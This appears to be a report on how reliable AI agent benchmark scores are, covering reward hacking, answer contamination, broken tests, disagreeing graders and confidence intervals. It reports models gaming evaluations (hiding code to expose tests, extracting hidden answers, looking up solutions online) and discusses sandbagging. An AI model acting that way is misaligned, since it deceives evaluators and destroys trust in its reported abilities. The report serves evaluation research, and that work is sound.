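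CAISI published the review in late 2025, and its low rates are a poor guide to newer models. The Decoder, a news site, reports that every frontier model the UK's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

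Cheating on this scale can decide which model looks best. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that GPT-5.4's time horizon is about 13 hours if reward hacks count as successes and 5.7 hours if they count as failures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead by the first count and far behind by the second. Smith's article is AI-generated and relays METR's results secondhand, so its exact figures call for some caution.

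METR's standard practice is to count a detected hack as a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure: language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several people review the flagged runs and settle the scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published the result under three different rules:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
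- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting a hack as a failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have completed the task without the shortcut. Discarding the hacked runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting hacks as successes credits the model with work it did not do, though a regulator worried about offensive hacking might find the hacks informative. The benefits agency can simply count hacks as failures, since a claimant gains nothing when an agent satisfies the grader without processing the claim.

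Most of these examples come from agents that found a loophole while trying to complete a task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for loopholes. The team, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, built an automated auditor and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It produced near-perfect scores on most of them without solving a single task. This shows how much a score could be inflated, but is little evidence of how much any published score was. Some of the flaws can be fixed. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, an extended version of the tool cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

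### Passes with the answer in hand

Solution contamination occurs when an agent finds the answer during the test. Cybench uses puzzles from past hacking competitions, and former competitors have published walkthroughs of many of them. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up the answer online and submitted it, and one in which o3 did. CAISI also reports that when another evaluator, Scale AI, blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%.

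Cutting off the internet prevents most lookups of this kind, but it also removes tools a real worker would have. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents can still install software and visit a short list of approved sites.

Running the test offline does not help if the model saw the answers in training. A developer may not know this has happened, because benchmarks made from public material can enter the training data along with other web content. Exposure to the answers in training was one of two reasons OpenAI gave for abandoning the best-known coding benchmark.

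### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. To pass a problem, an agent's code has to satisfy tests that the agent can't see. Developers soon reported the score with most major model releases. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it and recommended that others stop too.

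OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the agent had no way to know. One problem, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

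The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model often failed. Even so, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, are nearly impossible to pass on merit. An excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have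 leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and manually reviewed the examples it published.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check marked 27.4% as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 34.1%.

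The best models had meanwhile gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on those tasks in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80% must have earned at least 10 of those percentage points on broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Some of those passes probably went to incomplete work, since the engineers' most common complaint was that tests check too little. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions left out.

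Weak tests had distorted SWE-bench Verified too. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that incorrect fixes could pass, which made 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard wrong. The benchmark also rejected some correct fixes, and nobody can assume that the two kinds of error cancel out.

### Failures that are not the agent's fault

Broken tasks are the most common cause of false failures in these audits. The Decoder describes a SWE-Bench Pro task whose instructions specify a single space but whose hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

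False failures can also mislead research that treats a benchmark's verdicts as correct. In a second experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Mehta found that GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run but passed the tests in only 44% of them. On 19 of the 50 tasks, it failed all five runs, often with much the same code. Mehta concludes that the model kept misreading the problem. That may well be right for most of the tasks, and it is a good reason never to count a submitted fix as a pass. But tests that wrongly reject a correct fix would produce the same pattern. OpenAI found faulty tests in many of the benchmark's hardest problems, so some of the fixes counted as failures may have been correct.

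An agent may also fail because it refuses the task or because its tools don't work. The UK AI Security Institute found both problems when it analyzed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests. Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model declines to write an attack, the grader records a failure, and a reader may conclude that the model doesn't know how, even though it might write one for someone who finds a way around the refusal.

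Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, produces the same kind of error and is harder to detect. A model that recognizes a test might do badly on purpose, for example if it has reason to expect that high-scoring models will be restricted. The grader marks the answer wrong either way, and the transcript may look like an honest mistake. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes some of the behavior that sandbagging would involve. The model reasoned about its evaluation environment, and METR lists concealing misbehavior among its tendencies. But the cheating METR describes was meant to raise the score, so it was not sandbagging.

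Which error matters more depends on the decision. A buyer should worry most about false passes, because they lead to buying an agent that can't do the work. A false failure is worse for a regulator who is deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Graders that disagree about the same work

An agent's live work doesn't come with the answer key that most benchmarks have, so organizations often have a language model read the transcripts and decide whether each case went well. If they compare the resulting pass rate with a benchmark score, they are assuming that the language model and the benchmark's grader measure the same thing.

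Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this assumption on 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. They covered 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, with two agents, four combinations of safeguards and three repetitions. Several graders then scored the same conversations:

- The benchmark's own scoring, or native scoring, compared the final database and the agent's required actions with an answer key.
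- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript without the answer key.
- A trace check used one rule: did the agent change the database when it should have, and leave it alone when it should not?

Native scoring and the model judge agreed on only 56.2% of the conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed, but failed only 17 of those that native scoring passed. From these counts, the pass rate is 53% under native scoring and 96% under the judge. With the trace check, it is about 77%. An organization could therefore nearly double an agent's score by changing only the scoring method from native scoring to the judge.

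When the judge scored a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so repeating the measurement would not have exposed the problem.

To find out which grader was right, two people labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. They identified 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as canceling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. They judged 55 conversations correct in every respect. Im also tried a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same sample:

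| Grader | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Trace check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 58% | 0 | 40 |

The small judge passed nearly everything, probably because a polite and orderly conversation looks like a success. Giving it the policy document made almost no difference. The stronger judge did better than the small one without the document, but with it became so strict that it failed most of the good work. A buyer who is told only that "an advanced AI model" graded the results doesn't know whether the grader was lenient or strict.

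The trace check did surprisingly well for a rule that uses no AI, but it checks only whether the agent made a change, not what the change was. In the benefits agency, it would catch a payment to someone who is not entitled to one but miss a payment of the wrong amount. It also needs someone to specify in advance whether each case calls for a change.

The study included only eleven forbidden changes, and both agents were older models. One of the two human labelers was the study's author and the other was a colleague. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84% of the conversations, but on whether it had complied with policy in only 65%. Even after they met and narrowed the criterion, they agreed on compliance in only 74%. No automated grader did better on compliance than a rule that answers "compliant" every time. These limits affect the ranking of the graders more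 than the main result, which is how much the graders disagree. If one vendor reports a score from an answer key and another reports a score from a model judge, the agency can't compare the two scores.

### Checks to ask for

A reader who can't audit a benchmark can still ask whether the evaluator made a few simple checks.

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. It should score close to zero, and if it doesn't, a reader should judge every other score against that floor. Other useless strategies are worth trying too. In τ-bench, an agent that copies the whole database into its reply passes some tasks that the do-nothing agent fails, because the grader only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the answer. Evaluators can also include tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so that any pass is a sign of cheating. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic did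 this with common benchmarks, and CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

The opposite check is to submit work known to be correct, which should pass every time. One correct solution is not enough. In SWE-bench Verified, the official fixes pass because the tests came from the same code changes, but the tests reject some other correct fixes. The agency could have two experienced officers process the 50 claims separately and submit both sets. If the grader fails an officer's work, someone should find out whether the officer or the grader was wrong.

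Someone should also read transcripts, including those of runs that passed. If 4.8% of runs involve cheating, as in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a person who reads 20 random transcripts has a 37% chance of seeing none of it. Reading 61 lowers that chance to 5%. For large evaluations, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having language models flag suspicious runs and people check them. CAISI found it useful to start with model reviewers that flagged too much, and to give them the intended solution so they could recognize unintended ones. The agency has only 100 transcripts, 50 from each agent, so its officers can read them all.

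Finally, the evaluator should compare the grader's verdicts with those of experts who have not seen the grader's. A single agreement rate is not very informative, because if 90% of an agent's work is good, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time. The reader needs to know how much bad work the grader passed and how much good work it failed. These figures should preferably be reported for each agent, because one that writes persuasive letters may get more false passes from a model judge than one that doesn't. In the agency's test, four false passes among Agent A's 36 would erase its lead over Agent B.

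## Working out how uncertain a score is

Suppose the agency's officers read all 100 transcripts and agree with all the grader's verdicts. Agent A then did handle 36 of the 50 claims correctly. But the agency could just as easily have picked 50 other claims of the same kind, and A might have passed 31 of those, or 40. Using only the score and the number of tasks, the agency can estimate how much such results would vary.

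### The standard error of a pass rate

Let p be the share of all such claims that Agent A would pass. Each test task adds 1 to the total with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average contribution is p. A pass lies 1 − p above that average, and a failure lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

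If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, and the number of passes in n tasks has a variance of np(1 − p). The pass rate is that number divided by n. Dividing by n divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The agency doesn't know p, so it uses the observed 0.72. That gives a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. When results follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore 72% plus or minus 12.4 points, or 59.6% to 84.4%.

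This calculation has a small flaw: the spread of the scores depends on the true pass rate, but the agency used the observed one. An interval proposed by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927 avoids the problem. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 72%, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. For Agent A, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 58.3% to 82.5%. At the lower limit, for example, the standard error is 7.0 points, which puts 72% 1.96 standard errors away.

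The 95% means that if many agencies each tested the agent on their own 50 claims and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 500 claims and the same score, the interval would shrink to about 4 points either side of the score.

These formulas are decades old, but much of their current use in AI testing goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, complained that research on evaluations had largely ignored what other sciences know about analyzing experiments. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population of similar questions, and recommends that evaluators report the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

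### Related tasks carry less information

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the agency's test designers invented ten households and wrote five claims for each. An agent that misreads one household's tenancy agreement may then fail all five of that household's claims, so the 50 results contain less information than 50 unrelated ones.

If any two of a household's five claims have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The test is then as informative as one with 50/3, or about 17, independent tasks. The standard error rises to 11 points and the interval to about 22 points either side. This interval is still slightly too narrow, because the multiplier of 1.96 assumes many groups. For ten groups, the standard correction raises the multiplier to 2.26 and the margin to about 25 points.

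The agency wouldn't normally know the correlation in advance, but Miller's formula for clustered standard errors estimates its effect from the results. For every pair of tasks in the same group, the formula multiplies the two scores' differences from the average score, then adds up the products. If related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If they don't, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

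The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which repeats 250 math problems in several languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added just 10%. A reader therefore needs to know how many groups a test has as well as how many tasks.

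### Comparing Agents A and B

Agent B's Wilson interval runs from about 50% to 76%, so it overlaps Agent A's. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is well established, although people often take overlap to mean that the systems are indistinguishable. An interval for the difference itself is a better way to compare them.

If the agency has only the two totals, it has to treat them as separate experiments. The variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(6.3² + 6.8²), or about 9.3 points. The interval is 8 points plus or minus 18, so Agent A could be anywhere from 26 points better than B to 10 points worse.

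But both agents took the same 50 tasks, and the agency has the results for each one:

| | B passed | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A passed | 29 | 7 |
| A failed | 3 | 11 |

The agency can't learn which agent is better from the 40 tasks on which both had the same result. The score difference is +1 on seven tasks, −1 on three and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.08 and its variance is 10/50 − 0.08², or about 0.194, so the standard error is √(0.194/50), or 6.2 points. The interval shrinks to 8 points plus or minus 12, or from −4 to +20.

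The comparison is more precise because it removes the luck that the agents share. If the test happens to contain unusually hard claims, both scores fall, and the gap stays about the same. Miller describes this as a "free" gain in precision because it takes no extra testing. It requires both agents' results for each task, so a buyer should ask vendors for those as well as the totals.

Even the narrower interval includes zero, so the agency can't rule out that the agents are equally good. Ten tosses of a fair coin would produce a split of 7 to 3 or a more lopsided one about 34% of the time. That doesn't show that the agents are equal, because the data fit a 15-point advantage for A better than they fit a tie. The observed difference of 8 points is slightly closer to 15 than to 0.

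Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher on a coding test and 2.7 points higher on MGSM, while Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on a math test. Only Galleon's lead, the smallest of the three, is statistically significant, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. That lead is based on 5,000 questions. The coding test has only 164, and MGSM's questions are related to one another, so neither of Dreadnought's leads can be distinguished from noise.

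The more agents an agency compares, the more likely it is that some difference will look significant by chance. If it makes 20 comparisons between equally good agents at the 95% level, it should expect about one such result. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a free software library for these calculations, re-analyzed a public ranking of models with a correction for this and found that a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant.

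### How many tasks a test needs

The agency can rearrange the formula to find how many tasks it needs for a given margin. For a margin of 3 points on a score near 72%, it needs 1.96² × 0.72 × 0.28 / 0.03², or about 860 independent tasks. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

Detecting a 3-point difference between two agents is a separate problem, and usually a harder one. The test has to be large enough that a real difference of that size would probably show up as significant. Evaluators commonly aim for an 80% chance, which they call 80% power. Miller's formula, when each agent attempts each task once, is:

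n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the task-by-task difference) / (gap to detect)²

The 0.84 is added to give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. In Miller's example, a variance of 1/9 and a gap of 3 points require 969 questions, and the paper suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The example assumes that a model's answers to a given question don't vary randomly. Agents A and B disagreed on a fifth of their tasks, which means a larger variance, so the agency would need about 1,740 tasks to detect a 3-point gap between them.

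At that rate of disagreement, tests of different sizes would achieve roughly the following:

| Independent tasks | Margin on a score of 72% | Gap between agents detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points | 17 points |
| 200 | ±6 points | 9 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | 6 points |
| 860 | ±3 points | 4 points |
| 2,000 | ±2 points | 3 points |

So the agency's test was unlikely to show whether an 8-point difference was real. About 240 tasks would have given it a fair chance. The agency could have worked this out before spending anything, from a rough guess at how often the agents would disagree. Repeated attempts at the same tasks also reduce some of the noise, but they can't make up for a narrow selection of tasks.

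### The objection from small tests

Both the usual interval and Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that many specialized tests have too few tasks for this approximation to work. The tests that most resemble real work are often the smallest because they need tasks written by experts, which are expensive.

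Researchers simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. They had chosen the true accuracy, so they could count how often each type of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

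The usual formula fails most obviously near 0% and 100%. If an agent passed all 50 tasks, its standard error would be √(1 × 0 / 50) = 0, and the formula would imply that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 93% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every true pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For Agent A, it gives almost the same range as the Wilson interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it can also give the probability that A is better than B, which is about 80% based on the two totals. Critics of Bayesian methods object that the answer depends on the starting assumption, and an agency with good reason to favor one vendor beforehand would get a different figure.

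The choice of formula hardly matters for a single score of 72%, where the usual interval and the Wilson interval differ by less than 2 points at either end, but it can matter for a comparison. Suppose Agent A had passed four tasks that B failed, and B had passed none that A failed. The totals would still be 36 and 32, but the usual paired formula would give an interval from about +0.5 to +15.5 points. Because that interval excludes zero, the agency would conclude that A is better. But if the agents were equally good, all four tasks would still favor the same agent one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence on which to award a contract.

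Miller recommends the theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands, so the two papers are mostly compatible. They differ more over small tests with related tasks. In simulations of such tests, Miller's clustered formula also produced intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should. An agency with ten households of five claims would need that method or, preferably, more households.

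### These tasks, or all tasks like them

All these intervals treat the 50 tasks as a sample. The agency knows exactly how Agent A did on those tasks, but the intervals express uncertainty about how it would do on similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those.

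Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different uncertainties. If Agent A always handles the same claim the same way, its benchmark accuracy is 72% with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy still has an interval from about 58% to 82%. If its handling varies between runs, its benchmark accuracy is uncertain too, but only because of that variation.

A buyer nearly always wants generalized accuracy, because future claims will differ from the 50 in the test. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its agent beat a rival on a benchmark, even if there is only weak evidence that it would do so on similar tasks.

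Keller and colleagues also recommend the generalized linear mixed model, a method that AI evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form, it gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. The method estimates the abilities and difficulties together and treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider distribution. Because every system answers the same questions, each system's results help show how hard the questions were for the others.

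They tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but their intervals differed in width. The simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging several attempts at each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula's intervals were much too wide because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, which benchmark accuracy treats as fixed.

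The mixed model can also be used to identify the sources of uncertainty. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. The logic questions were more alike in difficulty, but answers to the same question varied more. Adding questions would therefore do most to reduce the uncertainty in the table score, while repeated attempts at each question would help more with the logic score.

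The extra precision depends on assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these against the data, and that the estimated difficulties can expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulties estimated from the models' answers. But those estimates used 22 models, which provide far more information about difficulty than the agency's two agents could. For a test of 50 tasks and two products, the Wilson interval and the paired comparison are probably enough.

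### METR's time horizon

A pass rate is one of the simplest scores. The time horizon needs a more complex calculation and has much wider uncertainty intervals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as a scale for comparing models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to complete tasks that METR predicts the model will succeed at half the time. The model is usually several times faster than humans on the tasks it completes.

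METR's suite in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to do the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the others it used estimates. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. A March analysis by METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as:

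chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The slope β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.

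For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's results imply a horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because the slope is very gentle, a small change in success rates changes the horizon a lot. If the model succeeded on 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would be nearly 17 hours.

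METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap that accounts for the grouping of tasks into families. It draws task families at random from the roughly 80 in the suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. The spread of the horizons over many repetitions gives the interval.

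METR's Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the model passes most of what is there. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is an extrapolation. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. When reward hacks count as successes, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by one hour, but a lead that small means very little with intervals this wide.

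Each of these intervals also describes only one model. METR's March analysis fits each model and draws its bootstrap samples separately. Because the models METR tests attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison could show that one is better than another even where their intervals overlap.

METR has since turned to harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on those tasks. In the report's full title, they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tasks changed along with the models, so the rise from 12 to 27 hours doesn't cleanly measure progress.

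### What METR's interval leaves out

The interval for Opus 4.6 accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source. It doesn't account for the choice of curve or for errors in the human times. METR's March analysis tested how much those two matter.

Because of the curve's shape, better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently, and a gentler curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Using other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) by up to 100%.

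Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates for other tasks fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR can't rule out that the right correction is zero.

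A few tasks can also have a large effect on a score. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the Opus 4.6 horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of machine learning tasks that the model may simply be good at. Contamination is another possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them.

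Most of these alternatives stay inside the published interval, which gives some reassurance that it is wide enough. However, most of METR's alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so their effects do not cancel out as random errors would.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the times of successful human attempts. Counting failed attempts makes the tasks look longer and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Adding the random uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

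The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. However, METR may have used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would distort long tasks more than short ones and could change the doubling time.

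Even a precise doubling time needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

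It is also uncertain which tasks the suite represents. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, it stressed that it is important to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. In another note that month, METR (2026) conceded that this distribution is not very well defined. All the tasks in the suite are self-contained, for instance, while most human projects that last for months involve working with other people. Redrawing samples from self-contained tasks cannot show how a model would do on collaborative ones.

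### A narrow interval around the wrong number

The same limitation applies to the agency's much simpler test. Its interval assumes that the 50 claims are a random sample of the claims that matter. If officers wrote them from memory, they probably chose memorable cases, and the interval describes how Agent A would do on other memorable claims.

A larger test can make a bias more misleading. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 8% of Agent A's work, so that the agent scores 72% but handles only 64% of claims correctly. With 50 tasks, the interval runs from 58% to 82%, which still includes the correct figure of 64%. With 5,000 tasks and the same grader, the interval runs from about 71% to 73% and excludes it.

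## How scores change with repeated runs and with the test setup

The agency has run each agent on each claim only once. If it reran the same 50 claims with nothing changed, Agent A would probably not pass exactly the same 36.

### Why the same task can end differently

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same task always produces the same run.

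In practice, an agent can produce different results when the same test is repeated. Computers round their arithmetic, so the result of a sum can depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order can change with how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The environment also varies, since a database may answer quickly in one run and time out in the next.

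Each token a model generates depends on all the text before it, so small differences between runs tend to grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model had to add a feature to the part of a web framework that splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

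An early mistake can also spoil later steps without the agent noticing. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to register a company as a customer in an accounting program, but it also filled in the name of the company's contact person, so the program created a personal account instead. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong customer, checked the account balance and concluded that nothing was wrong. It lost 10 of the 33 available points because of that one mistake. A benefits agent that registers a claim under the wrong member of a household could go wrong in the same way.

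### How far scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, at two temperature settings each. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% with identical settings. Scores at temperature 0 varied about as much as scores at the usual settings. A developer who runs an old and a new version once each and announces a 3-point improvement may therefore be reporting random variation.

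The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, a researcher needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and about 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Scores vary more between runs on a smaller test because luck averages out less over fewer tasks. With 50 tasks of the same kind instead of 500, the standard deviation would be √10 times larger, or nearly 5 points, which is two or three claims for the agency.

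Repeating the test reduces this noise, but only up to a point. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the agent's chance of passing task i, and p the average of those chances. The variance of a single result, p(1 − p), then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) + variance of the p<sub>i</sub>

The variance in an agent's score has two parts. The first is luck within each task, and the second comes from some tasks being harder than others. If the agency runs every task K times and averages the results, it divides the first part by K and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the two parts are equal for Agent A. Ten runs of the 50 claims would then narrow its interval from about 12 points either side to about 9, and further runs would barely narrow it more. Using the same 500 runs on 500 different claims would narrow it to about 4. Repeat runs are therefore a poor substitute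 for more tasks, but they show how dependably the agent handles each claim, which a single run can't.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated a single task many more times. They combined three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, and the starting program scored 0.715.

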